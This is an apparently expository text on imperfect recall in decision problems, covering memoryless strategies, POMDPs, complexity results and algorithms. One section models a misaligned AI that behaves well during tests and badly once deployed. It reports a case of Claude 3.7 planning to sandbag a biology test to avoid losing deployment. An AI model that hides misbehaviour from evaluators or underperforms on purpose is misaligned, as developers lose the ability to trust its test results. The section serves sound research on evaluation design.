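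As a strategy spreads through a population, it meets copies of itself more often. *The Art of War* therefore stresses how well a strategy does against itself, and cites Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that generous strategies succeed in evolving populations. It also points out a gap in the argument that memory makes no difference. When two players with long memories meet, neither faces a memory-one opponent, so their scores may depend on how much they remember.

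Memory can also help a player who faces several opponents. The short-memory strategy equivalent to Y's long-memory one depends on how often each history occurs, which depends on the opponent, X. A long-memory strategy that adapts to its opponents can therefore correspond to a different short-memory strategy against each of them. Y doesn't know in advance which short-memory strategy to use, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) observes, and would have to play or simulate the match to find out.

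*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) provides evidence that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform memory-one strategies when there are several opponents. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) suggests that short memories are enough for players who only want to avoid being outscored, but that cooperation seems to require longer ones. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

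### A bot that forgets the free trial

In the prisoner's dilemma, players need memory to punish defectors. In a game from *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, memory instead helps a player to cheat. Alice can let an investment bot manage her money, starting with a free trial. If the bot misbehaves in the trial, the game ends and she gets a small compensation. If it behaves well, it gains access to her money, and can then either invest it for both of them or run off with it. With one choice of the small amounts, the payoffs are:

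| What happens | Bot | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| The bot misbehaves in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| The bot behaves well both times | 2 | 1 |
| The bot behaves well in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the bot can't tell whether the trial is over. It is absentminded, so it must behave well with the same probability p both times. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

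2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²

which rises all the way to p = 1. A bot that misbehaves now and then loses more from ruining trials than it gains from stealing. Alice earns p² + 0.2(1 − p) by trusting it, which is at least 0.19 for every p, so she always does better to trust it than to walk away. In the only equilibrium, she trusts the bot and it behaves well both times, so the bot earns 2 and Alice earns 1.

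If Alice trusts a bot with perfect recall, it will behave well in the trial and then take the money. Alice can predict this, so she walks away. Perfect recall therefore lowers the bot's payoff from 2 to 0 and Alice's from 1 to 0.1. The value of recall, which is the bot's payoff with recall divided by its payoff without it, is 0.

The bot has reason to promise that it will ignore what it remembers, but once it had Alice's money, it would earn more by breaking the promise. Recall hurts the bot only because Alice knows about it, and a bot that secretly remembered the trial would earn 3.

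Forgetting also leads the bot to behave well every time only if the gain from stealing is small enough. If stealing earned the bot T instead of 3, its expected payoff would be 2p² + Tp(1 − p), and behaving well every time would be optimal only if T were at most 4. With T = 5, the bot would behave well with probability 5/6. With n trials, all indistinguishable from the real thing, the limit on T rises to 2(n + 1), because a bot that sometimes misbehaves is more likely to do so in at least one of them when there are more trials.

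The same idea may apply to bargaining. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), an agent that forgets past offers can't use its reputation to back up threats, which may make agreements easier to reach. This only works if the other parties believe that it forgets. The paper suggests running an AI agent on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which rules the agent follows, including when it must forget.

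### Can recall hurt a player who is alone?

Recall can't hurt a lone player who plays optimally, since the player can ignore what it remembers and no other player can react to the change. This argument fails if we assume only that the player reaches a causal or evidential equilibrium. Recall adds new strategies, and some of them may be bad equilibria. In an example based on one from *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, a player chooses L or R twice. LL earns 1, RL earns 0.1 and anything else earns nothing. If the player forgets its first choice, L is the better second choice whatever the first one was. L is then also the better first choice, so the only equilibrium is to play LL and earn 1.

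With recall, the player can plan a different second choice after each first choice. Suppose it plans to play R and then L, but would play R second if it had played L first. This plan earns 0.1. Changing only the first choice would lead to LR, which earns nothing. Changing only the response to L makes no difference, because the player never plays L first. The plan is therefore both a causal and an evidential equilibrium, and the worst equilibrium with recall earns a tenth as much as the worst one without it.

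We can rule out such plans by requiring the player to choose sensibly even in situations it reaches only by accident. To do this, we consider strategies that give every move at least a small positive probability, and then let that minimum shrink to zero. If the player has perfect recall, only optimal plans pass this stricter test, so gaining perfect recall can't hurt. But *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* shows that even under this test, restoring only part of a player's memory can create a worse equilibrium.

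### Tests that an AI can't recognise

Developers test AI systems before deploying them, and a system with harmful aims may behave well until the tests are over. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens if the system can't tell tests from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests. Such a system is in much the same position as Alice's bot.

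In their model, the developer deploys the system only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned system earns R if it behaves badly once deployed, loses 1 if it behaves well, and gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it. If it behaves well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

pᴺ[R(1 − p) − p]

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]. For R = 4, the results are:

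| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.000005 |

The falling numbers in the last column reflect the *screening* effect, since a misaligned system becomes less and less likely to pass, while an aligned one always passes. The *disciplining* effect is that a misaligned system that passes still behaves well most of the time. Its chance of behaving well can't exceed 0.8 here, because above that level deployment would be worth less to the system than not being deployed.

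The system must also forget earlier tests, as an example from Tewolde and colleagues shows. A developer runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and then deploys the system if it has behaved well. Once deployed, the system earns 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it can't tell a test from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests, it does best to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives a 22% chance of misbehaviour in deployment. If it remembers how many tests it has passed, it can behave well twice and then badly, because it knows there is no third test. This raises the chance of misbehaviour in deployment to 64%.

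For these effects to hold, the developer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and recognise bad behaviour, and the system's goals must concern only what happens in deployment. Chen and colleagues also assume that the system follows the plan that is best at the start, unlike a driver who changes plans at the junction. Some clues about whether a task is a test or real do no lasting harm to screening if every clue the system might see also appears often enough in tests. Screening doesn't require the developer to commit to a policy in advance, but getting the most out of disciplining does. If the system has perfect recall, a developer can still keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random, but this helps only if the developer can commit to deploying it on schedule.

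*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows that test results can be far less informative when a system can recognise tests. Suppose a system is as likely to be misaligned as not, and a misaligned one would misbehave in 1% of tasks, at random. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned system that can recognise tests can pass all of them and misbehave later, so the odds stay at 50:50. The paper notes that some language models have already recognised tests. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers in a biology test because the instructions implied that a high score would prevent its deployment. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics, and gave the correct answers.

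## How hard is it to find the best memoryless strategy?

In most of the examples so far, we found the best memoryless strategy by comparing a few rules or setting a derivative to zero. Larger problems have too many rules to compare. With 100 observations and 100 moves, there are 10²⁰⁰ deterministic memoryless strategies. An MDP can have just as many, but we can find the best one quickly by working backwards from the last round. When observations hide part of the state, this doesn't work, and no known method is both fast and certain to find the best strategy in every problem.

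### Why working backwards fails

In an MDP with a fixed last round, the best last move in each state doesn't depend on how the player got there. We can therefore settle the last round first, then the one before it, and so on. With ambiguous observations, the value of making move a after observation o in round t is

Q̄ₜ(o, a) = Σ P(sₜ = s | oₜ = o) Qₜ(s, a)

where the sum runs over states s, and Qₜ(s, a) is the expected payoff from making move a in state s and following the strategy from then on. The first factor depends on the player's rules for earlier rounds and the second on its rules for later ones, so there is no round that we can settle first.

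Suppose the office plant's roots are equally likely to start dry or soaked, and the caretaker has a clock. If the plant still droops on the second morning, the first move was the wrong one, so the best second move is the opposite of the first. Counting the points on the second and third mornings gives these averages:

| First morning | Second morning, if the plant still droops | Average points |
|---|---|---|
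| Water | Water | 1/2 |
| Water | Wait | 1 |
| Wait | Water | 1 |
| Wait | Wait | 1/2 |

Without a clock, the rounds are even more entangled, because the same rule applies in all of them.

### Payoffs as polynomials

In a game tree, the expected payoff is the sum, over all leaves, of each leaf's payoff times the probabilities of the moves leading to it. It is therefore a polynomial in the player's probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the absentminded driver. Finding the best behaviour strategy means maximising this polynomial, subject to the probabilities at each information set being non-negative and adding up to 1.

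We can also go the other way and turn any polynomial into a game. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1:

1. Each variable becomes an information set with two moves, left and right. The variable's value is the probability of going left there.
2. Each term becomes a branch of the tree. There are two terms, so chance picks each branch with probability 1/2.
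3. On the first branch, the player decides at x, at x again, and then at y. On the second, it decides at x, y and z.
4. The player earns nothing unless it goes left every time. If it does, its payoff is the term's coefficient times the number of terms, which is 4 on the first branch and −6 on the second.

The expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, which is the original polynomial. The best strategy is to go left at x and y and right at z, for a payoff of 2. Because of the square in x²y, one play visits x twice, which makes the player absentminded.

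Both conversions are quick, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. In a POMDP that never ends, the discounted payoff is a ratio of polynomials instead.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no problem of whether some strategy can earn at least a given target. Anyone who can solve this problem can get steadily closer to the best payoff by raising the target after each yes and lowering it after each no.

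An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every yes answer has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 bring a proof no closer.

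Finding the best deterministic memoryless strategy in a POMDP is NP-complete. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) trace this result to a 1994 paper by Michael Littman and earlier work by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. Checking a given strategy is easy because, once we fix the player's table, only chance is left, and we can find the payoff by solving a system of linear equations.

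Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the problem is also NP-hard for game trees. An example shows why. A caterer has to choose a menu for a party. Each guest has wishes about three different items, such as "wine" or "no fish", and is happy if at least one wish is met. In the game version, chance picks a guest, and a clerk asks the player about the three items on that guest's list, one at a time. The player hears only the item's name and doesn't remember any earlier questions or answers. The player earns a point if the guest is happy.

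Each item is one information set, so a deterministic strategy is a menu, and its expected payoff is the share of guests it pleases. The player can be sure of a point only if some menu pleases everyone. Deciding whether such a menu exists is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. The player is never absentminded, so randomising doesn't help. With recall, the player could answer differently about wine depending on the earlier questions, so a single menu would no longer have to please everyone.

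The problem stays hard even if a rough answer is enough. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we know that either some strategy earns at least v or every strategy earns at most v − ε. Tewolde and colleagues report that telling these two cases apart is NP-complete for any fixed ε below 1/8. The caterer's problem suggests where 1/8 comes from. If the caterer tosses a coin for each item, each guest has a 1/8 chance of having all three wishes fail, so on average 7/8 of the guests are happy. There is therefore always a menu that pleases at least 7/8 of them, and a perfect menu can please at most 1/8 more.

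Absentmindedness can make the problem hard even when the game has only one information set, where we could otherwise just compare the moves. Tewolde and colleagues show that even if no play of such a game has more than three steps, no algorithm running in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε can find a strategy whose payoff falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction ε of the payoff range, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

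### A guard who sees nothing

Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best randomized memoryless strategy in a POMDP is NP-hard, even for a *blind* player, who observes nothing and so chooses only one set of probabilities. We can picture their construction as a building where every room adjoins exactly three others and a guard checks one room each night. The guard pays a fine of 1 for checking the same room as the night before or one next to it.

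The room before the first night is random, so every strategy has the same expected fine that night. On each later night, the expected fine is the chance that two independent draws pick the same room or adjacent ones. If the guard chooses evenly among k rooms, no two of which are adjacent, the fine applies only when the same room is drawn twice, with probability 1/k. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the lowest possible expected fine is 1/k, with k as large as possible. For example, if eight rooms are connected like the corners of a cube, the guard can choose evenly among four with no two adjacent and pay 1/4 a night on average, but would pay 1/2 by choosing evenly among all eight.

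Knowing the best strategy therefore gives us the size of the largest set of rooms with no two adjacent, which is NP-hard to find. The difficulty comes entirely from randomising. A deterministic blind guard checks the same room forever, so we only need to compare n rooms. A guard who remembers the previous night can alternate between two rooms that aren't adjacent and never incur another penalty.

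Some blind problems are easy, however. Vlassis and colleagues consider games where each move is as likely to take the player from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and where the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The best blind strategy is then to repeat a single move, so we can find it by testing each move in turn.

### Comparing sums of square roots

A second construction shows that random strategies bring another difficulty. One of n alarms is ringing, each with probability 1/n. Alarm i costs cᵢ per round until the player presses button i. The player can't hear the alarms or remember which buttons it has tried, so it presses button i with the same probability πᵢ in every round. With ε = γ/(1 − γ) and the usual scaling, the expected cost is

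(1/n) Σ cᵢ/(1 + επᵢ)

If γ is large enough, the player does best to make each 1 + επᵢ proportional to √cᵢ, and the lowest cost is

(Σ √cᵢ)² / (n(n + ε))

Suppose there are two alarms, with costs 2 and 3, and γ = 8/9, so ε = 8. The player should press the first button with probability (10√6 − 21)/8, or about 0.437. The cost is then (√2 + √3)²/20, or about 0.495. To decide whether the player can meet a target cost, we have to compare √2 + √3 with another number.

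A pocket calculator is enough to compare a sum of two square roots with a target, but a sum of many might agree with the target for a huge number of decimal places before the two differ. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of places is always enough to compare them. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) calls finding a polynomial-time method a longstanding open problem. Nobody has even shown that the comparison is in NP. The random memoryless problem is at least as hard, so we don't know whether it is in NP either. A deterministic table is a short proof that we can check, but the best probabilities for a random strategy may be irrational and have no finite decimal expansion.

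There is also a limit to how hard the problem can be. It amounts to deciding whether certain polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers, which a computer can do with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. Problems solvable this way form the class *PSPACE*. In October 2026, *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gave a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that all such problems lie in the *counting hierarchy*, a family of classes within PSPACE that involve counting solutions. OpenAI released a similar proof of its own that month. The new bound is tighter, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

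### Is it easier with full recall?

Whether memory makes the search easier depends on how we describe the problem:

| Problem | Deterministic memoryless | Random memoryless | Full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game tree | NP-complete | At least NP-hard, in PSPACE | Polynomial time |
| POMDP with a fixed number of rounds, player with a clock | NP-complete | The same, since randomising doesn't help | PSPACE-complete |
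| POMDP that never ends | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Undecidable |

*PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest in PSPACE, and researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

In a game tree with perfect recall, all the nodes in an information set follow the same earlier moves by the player. The player's strategy therefore doesn't affect how likely these nodes are relative to one another, so working backwards succeeds again. Tewolde and colleagues report that finding the exact best randomized memoryless strategy on a tree is as hard as any question about real solutions of polynomial inequalities.

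Unrolling a POMDP also gives a tree with perfect recall, but the tree is enormous. With two observations and two moves, ten rounds already produce 699,050 information sets, and twenty produce more than 700 billion, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree isn't fast relative to the size of the POMDP. A memoryless strategy stays the same length as the number of rounds grows, so forgetting makes the search easier in a POMDP, even though it makes the search harder in a tree.

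The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes *quasipolynomial* algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games on graphs. The running time of these algorithms grows only a little faster than a polynomial.

### Changing the order of moves

The best memoryless strategy is easy to find when a player has *A-loss recall*, which means that it confuses nodes only because it has forgotten one of its own moves. Whenever two nodes look the same, the player's moves on the way to them were either identical or first differed at an information set that both paths visit. If the moves differed, a player with a deterministic plan knows which move it would have made there, so it can rule out at least one of the two paths. It can then follow the best plan for the game with perfect recall, which we can find by working backwards.

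Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this to games that have A-loss recall only after reordering. In one of their examples, a die shows 0, 1 or 2, and two teammates, Alice and Bob, each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match when the number is even or differ when it is odd. Alice can see whether the die shows 2, but can't tell 0 from 1. Bob sees neither the die nor Alice's choice.

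If we treat the team as one player who moves first as Alice and then as Bob, this player forgets something about the die roll, which is not one of its own moves. But neither teammate sees the other's choice, so we can let Bob choose first instead. The player then forgets only its own earlier choice as Bob before moving as Alice, so it has A-loss recall. The payoff polynomial stays the same, because the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter. The team can win at most two times in three, for instance by always choosing heads.

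To find a suitable order, their algorithm looks for an information set that every play visits, moves it to the start, and repeats the search on what follows each move. If the plays split into groups with no information sets in common, it treats each group separately. If neither step is possible, no reordering works. The algorithm never has to undo a choice, so its running time is proportional to the number of leaves.

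Reordering fails if Bob can see Alice's coin. Gimbert and colleagues show that we can still convert this game, and any other without absentmindedness, into one with A-loss recall by adding decisions, but the new tree may be exponentially larger. In one family of games, a tree with about n² leaves needs a replacement with about 2ⁿ leaves.

### Sweeping forward and backward

Since exact methods are slow in the worst case, many algorithms start with some strategy and improve it step by step. van Zuijlen and Antunes do this for deterministic clock strategies in POMDPs with a fixed number of rounds:

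1. Choose any starting strategy, and calculate Qₜ(s, a) for every round by working backwards.
2. Sweep forward from the first round. For each observation, switch to the move with the highest Q̄ₜ(o, a). Work out how likely each state now is in the next round, and go on to that round.
3. Sweep back from the last round. Choose the best move for each observation again, using the state probabilities from the forward sweep. Recalculate Q for the round before, and go on to that round.
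4. Repeat both sweeps until nothing changes.

Each improvement changes only one round and takes the others as given, so the payoff never falls. This guarantee doesn't hold when several rounds change at once. Suppose the caretaker plans to water a drooping plant on both mornings. Waiting on just one of the mornings, whichever it is, raises the average from half a point to a whole point. Waiting on both leaves it at half a point, and repeating the process switches both mornings back to watering.

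Moving between neighbouring rounds also saves work, because each step requires only one update of the state probabilities or of Q. An algorithm that always swept backwards would have to update the state probabilities for every round each time it jumped from the first round to the last, so with many rounds it would need almost twice as many updates per improvement.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes tested the algorithm on randomly generated POMDPs. On a problem with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 moves and 20 rounds, it took 0.7 seconds. A *policy gradient* method, which adjusts all the probabilities of a random strategy a little at a time, took 516 seconds to reach the same payoff. On a problem with 500 states, 100 observations, 100 moves and 50 rounds, the algorithm took 15 seconds, although there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ deterministic clock strategies.

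The algorithm found the best strategy on three problems small enough for the researchers to check every strategy. Random problems may be unusually easy for it, though, because they rarely contain long sequences of moves that are rewarded only if the player gets every move right.

### Regret matching

An absentminded player may need to randomise, which the sweeping algorithm doesn't allow. For game trees of any kind, Tewolde and colleagues adapted *regret matching*, a method that researchers had used mainly for two-player games such as poker. The variant called RM+ works like this:

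1. For each move at each information set, calculate the slope, which is the rate at which the payoff rises as that move becomes more likely.
2. Subtract the average slope at the information set, weighted by the current probabilities. Add the result to a running total for the move, called its *regret*.
3. Replace any negative regret with zero.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to the regrets, and start again. If all the regrets are zero, keep the old probabilities.

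For the absentminded driver, the slope is 2c + 4e for continuing and 4c for exiting, where c and e are the probabilities of the two moves. If the driver starts with a fair coin, the first steps are:

| Step | Chance of continuing | Slope for continuing | Slope for exiting | New regret for continuing | New regret for exiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
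| 3 | 0.200 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

After two wild swings, the driver is already close to the best value, 2/3. The steps shrink by themselves as the regrets build up.

The usual alternative is *projected gradient descent*, which shifts the probabilities by the slopes times a fixed step size and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The user has to choose the step size, and Tewolde and colleagues did so by trying four and keeping the one that worked fastest.

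They compared the methods on 61 problems of three kinds. Some are tests of an AI system that can't distinguish testing from deployment. Others resemble the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed, as a medical system might have to forget the details of unsuitable blood donors. The rest are random trees. The largest trees have millions of nodes.

| Method | Matched the best payoff any method found | Converged within the limits |
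|---|---|---|
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Plain regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| AMSGrad, a gradient method with adaptive steps | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 36.1% | 27.9% |

(The predictive version chooses its next step as if the latest slopes will come up again.)

The difference in payoff between RM+ and gradient descent was often small. On a Battleship problem with 10 million nodes, RM+ reached 24.76 and gradient descent 24.64. On the testing problems in the main results, their payoffs were the same. RM+ had a clearer advantage in speed. On a random tree with 18 million nodes, both reached 0.97, but RM+ took 24 minutes and gradient descent took more than two and a half hours.

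### What local methods can miss

None of these step-by-step methods is guaranteed to find the best strategy. The sweeping algorithm stops when no change to a single round helps, so it can get stuck at LL in the earlier game where LL earns 1 and RR earns 2.

Regret matching and gradient descent search for a point where no small shift in probability raises the payoff to first order, which is the same as a causal equilibrium. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) prove that RM+ comes within ε of such a point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. If there are several information sets and all regrets start at zero, as they usually do, the guarantee weakens to 1/ε⁸, so halving ε may multiply the number of steps by 256. Plain regret matching can take exponentially many steps, although it did almost as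 well as RM+ in the 61 tests.

Even this modest goal becomes hard when we demand extreme precision. According to Tewolde and colleagues, we can find an approximate causal equilibrium with error at most ε in polynomial time if the number of steps may grow with 1/ε. If the number of steps may grow only with the number of digits in ε, the problem is complete for a class called CLS, and researchers don't expect a polynomial-time algorithm.

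A causal equilibrium can also be almost worthless. Tewolde and colleagues describe a family of payoffs that includes

100x²⁰⁰ − 2x¹⁰⁰ + 0.01

where x is the probability of one move at a single information set. The payoff is 98.01 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 0. It falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, and only then climbs. Both regret matching and gradient descent therefore head for x = 0 from about 95% of random starting points.

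Sometimes only one of the methods fails. Suppose the prize is 16 points in the earlier game, where a player without any memory must choose L twice and then R twice. If the player chooses L with probability x, the expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2. Starting from x = 0.6, gradient descent with small steps moves towards 1/2. Regret matching jumps to x = 0, where the player earns nothing, and stays there because every slope is zero.

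Running an algorithm from several starting points helps, but can't rule out a better strategy elsewhere. Gurobi can, because it searches for a global optimum and proves, within a small tolerance, that nothing better exists. In these tests, it finished only on trees with up to about 100,000 nodes for the testing problems and 20,000 for the others. On a random tree with 35,000 nodes, it ran out of time after finding a strategy worth 1.00, while RM+ reached 0.92 in about a second and gradient descent reached 0.95 in about four.

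## How much memory is enough?

Most of the players so far have remembered either nothing or everything. A player with a small memory can sometimes do as well as one who remembers everything. The caretaker of the office plant, for instance, needed to remember only yesterday's move. The amount of memory needed depends on what the player has to remember and, in a game, on whether the opponent can see the player's memory.

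### Memory as part of the observation

Suppose a player in a POMDP has a memory with a fixed number of states. We can describe its situation as a new, larger POMDP:

- The state is a pair (s, m), where s is the old state and m is the memory state.
- The observation is a pair (o, m), so the player sees its own memory.
- The move is a pair (a, m′), which means "make move a and write m′ into the memory".
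- The reward is still r(s, a), and the next state is (s′, m′) with probability α(s′ | s, a).

A memoryless strategy in the larger problem is a rule π(a, m′ | o, m). Together with a starting memory state, this is a finite-memory strategy in the original problem. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use a version in which a fixed rule, such as "keep the last three observations", updates the memory, so the player chooses only a.

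Results about memoryless strategies therefore also apply to finite-memory strategies, including results on how hard it is to find the best one. Adding memory also makes the search larger. The office plant has 4 deterministic memoryless strategies, but one bit of memory doubles both the observations and the moves, which gives 4⁴ = 256 strategies.

### One bit in a corridor

A player stands at the start of a corridor, where a lamp shines green or red with equal probability. The player then walks past ten identical stretches of wall to a junction and earns a point for turning left if the lamp was green, or right if it was red.

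The junction looks the same in both cases, so a memoryless player earns 1/2 on average. A clock doesn't help, because the player arrives in the same round either way. With one bit of memory, the player can follow this table:

| Player sees | Memory | Move | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lamp | 0 or 1 | Walk | 0 |
| Red lamp | 0 or 1 | Walk | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | Walk | 0 |
| Wall | 1 | Walk | 1 |
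| Junction | 0 | Turn left | 0 |
| Junction | 1 | Turn right | 1 |

This always earns the point, so one bit restores everything the player lost by forgetting, however long the corridor is.

With n equally likely colours and n exits, a player with k memory states can choose the right exit with probability at most k/n, because it can match each memory state to only one exit. For the machine that displayed a four-digit code, one bit of memory raises the chance of typing the code correctly the second time from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The player needs 14 bits to be certain of typing it correctly.

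### Writing on the surroundings

A player can also store memory in its surroundings. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the example of putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. They call this *stigmergy*, a word for the way the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity. The office could do the same by leaving the watering can beside the pot after watering and in the cupboard otherwise. Each new caretaker could then tell whether the previous one had watered the plant.

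Peshkin and colleagues' main example is a cart that carries goods along a track from a loading point to an unloading point. It can recognise the two ends, but the places in between look alike, and it can't see whether it is loaded. A deterministic memoryless cart always goes the same way in the middle, so it never completes a second trip. If the ends are four steps apart and the cart tosses a fair coin at each place in between, it needs 16 steps on average to get from one end to the other. With one bit of external memory, the cart can record which end it visited last and make the trip in 4 steps.

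We can let a player write to memory by adding a separate move for changing each bit, but then writing takes up a round. Or we can combine every ordinary move with every possible content of the memory, as in the construction above. With four ordinary moves and five bits, the player then has 4 × 2⁵ = 128 moves to choose from instead of 4 + 5 = 9. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer separate writing moves, and suggest not discounting the rounds spent on them.

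### Clocks, windows and past moves

A player may not need a memory that it can write to freely. Three simpler additions are a clock, a *window* of recent observations, and a record of the player's own recent moves. The table shows whether each lets a player do as well as with full recall:

| Problem | Clock | Present and previous observation | Present observation and own last move | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
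| Plant on a turntable, in the dark | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Office plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cart with ends four steps apart | Yes, if it knows where it starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corridor with a lamp | No | No | No | Yes |

The last move is enough for the cart because it can keep going the same way until it reaches an end. In the corridor, a window would have to reach back to the lamp. But if the player could choose which side of the corridor to walk on, it could walk on the left after green and on the right after red, and its last move would serve as the bit.

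A player with a clock also never needs to randomise. We saw this for problems with a fixed last round, and Sinha and Mahajan prove it for discounted problems that never end, whatever finite memory the player has besides the clock. The same argument works one round at a time, and discounting makes the rounds still to be changed matter less and less.

However, a strategy with a clock that runs forever may need infinitely many tables of moves. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) studies *periodic* strategies, which repeat the same L tables in order. These are finite-memory strategies whose memory only counts rounds up to L and then starts again.

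In their example, a player moves along an endless row of cells and sees only the colour of its cell, which is one of two. Move 0 is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with ever larger gaps, and move 1 is correct in all the others. A correct move earns a point and leads to the next cell. A wrong one loses a point and sends the player back to the first cell. With γ = 0.9 and no scaling, a player with full recall earns 10, and so does a player with an unlimited clock, who can carry out the correct sequence without looking. The best deterministic periodic strategies earn:

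| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A player with period k cycles through k tables, so a period of 1 is memoryless play. Raising the period to a multiple of the old one never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the player can repeat the old cycle. For example, a player with six tables can go through a cycle of three twice. Other increases can lower the payoff, because a player with four tables can't imitate a cycle of three.

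Sinha and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns a periodic strategy by keeping a separate table of estimated values for each round of the cycle. They prove that it converges, but the strategy it converges to depends on how the player behaved while learning, because that behaviour affects how likely each hidden state is after a given observation.

### How far back does a window need to reach?

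Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, states that in some systems no window of observations, however long, determines the player's belief about the state unless the player also knows its past moves. The turntable in the dark is a simple case. The player can't tell which way the plant faces from even a thousand evenings of observations, but it can tell from the button it pressed yesterday.

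Kim shows that if the window includes the moves, the error in the player's belief shrinks exponentially with the window's length. The main condition is that two people who start with different beliefs, and then see the same observations and moves, come to agree exponentially fast on average. For example, suppose a hidden switch has a one in ten chance of flipping each day. Even without any clues, the difference between two people's estimates of its position shrinks by a fifth each day, so after ten days 11% of it is left. Old evidence about the switch goes out of date, so a player loses little by dropping it. In the corridor, however, the colour of the lamp matters as much at the junction as at the start, so a window one observation too short is useless.

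A longer window also gives a learning algorithm more strategies to get lost in. Anderson and Montúfar ran a policy gradient method from many random starting points on randomly generated POMDPs with two observations. They counted a run as poor if it ended more than 0.01 below the best run on the same problem with the same memory. These are the average shares of poor runs:

| Problem | No memory | One past observation | Two past observations | State visible |
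|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states, 2 moves | 31.5% | 11% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 states, 3 moves | 3% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 8 states, 2 moves | 20.5% | 26% | 31% | 0% |
| 8 states, 3 moves | 25.5% | 27.5% | 33% | 4.5% |

The shares varied so much between problems that the increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a steady fall. Each run is compared only with others that had the same memory, so the increases don't mean that memory lowered the payoffs. A longer window can't make the best available strategy worse, but it may increase the number of poor strategies where the algorithm can stop.

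### When does a player need the whole belief?

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which a memory, including the present observation, is as good as the whole history:

1. For each move, the memory predicts the expected reward as well as the whole history does.
2. For each move, the memory predicts its own next state as well as the whole history does.

The player can then treat the memory as the state of an MDP, so one deterministic table is optimal. The belief always meets both conditions, so a player who tracks it can discard the rest of the history. But there may be infinitely many beliefs, and computing them requires knowing how the system behaves.

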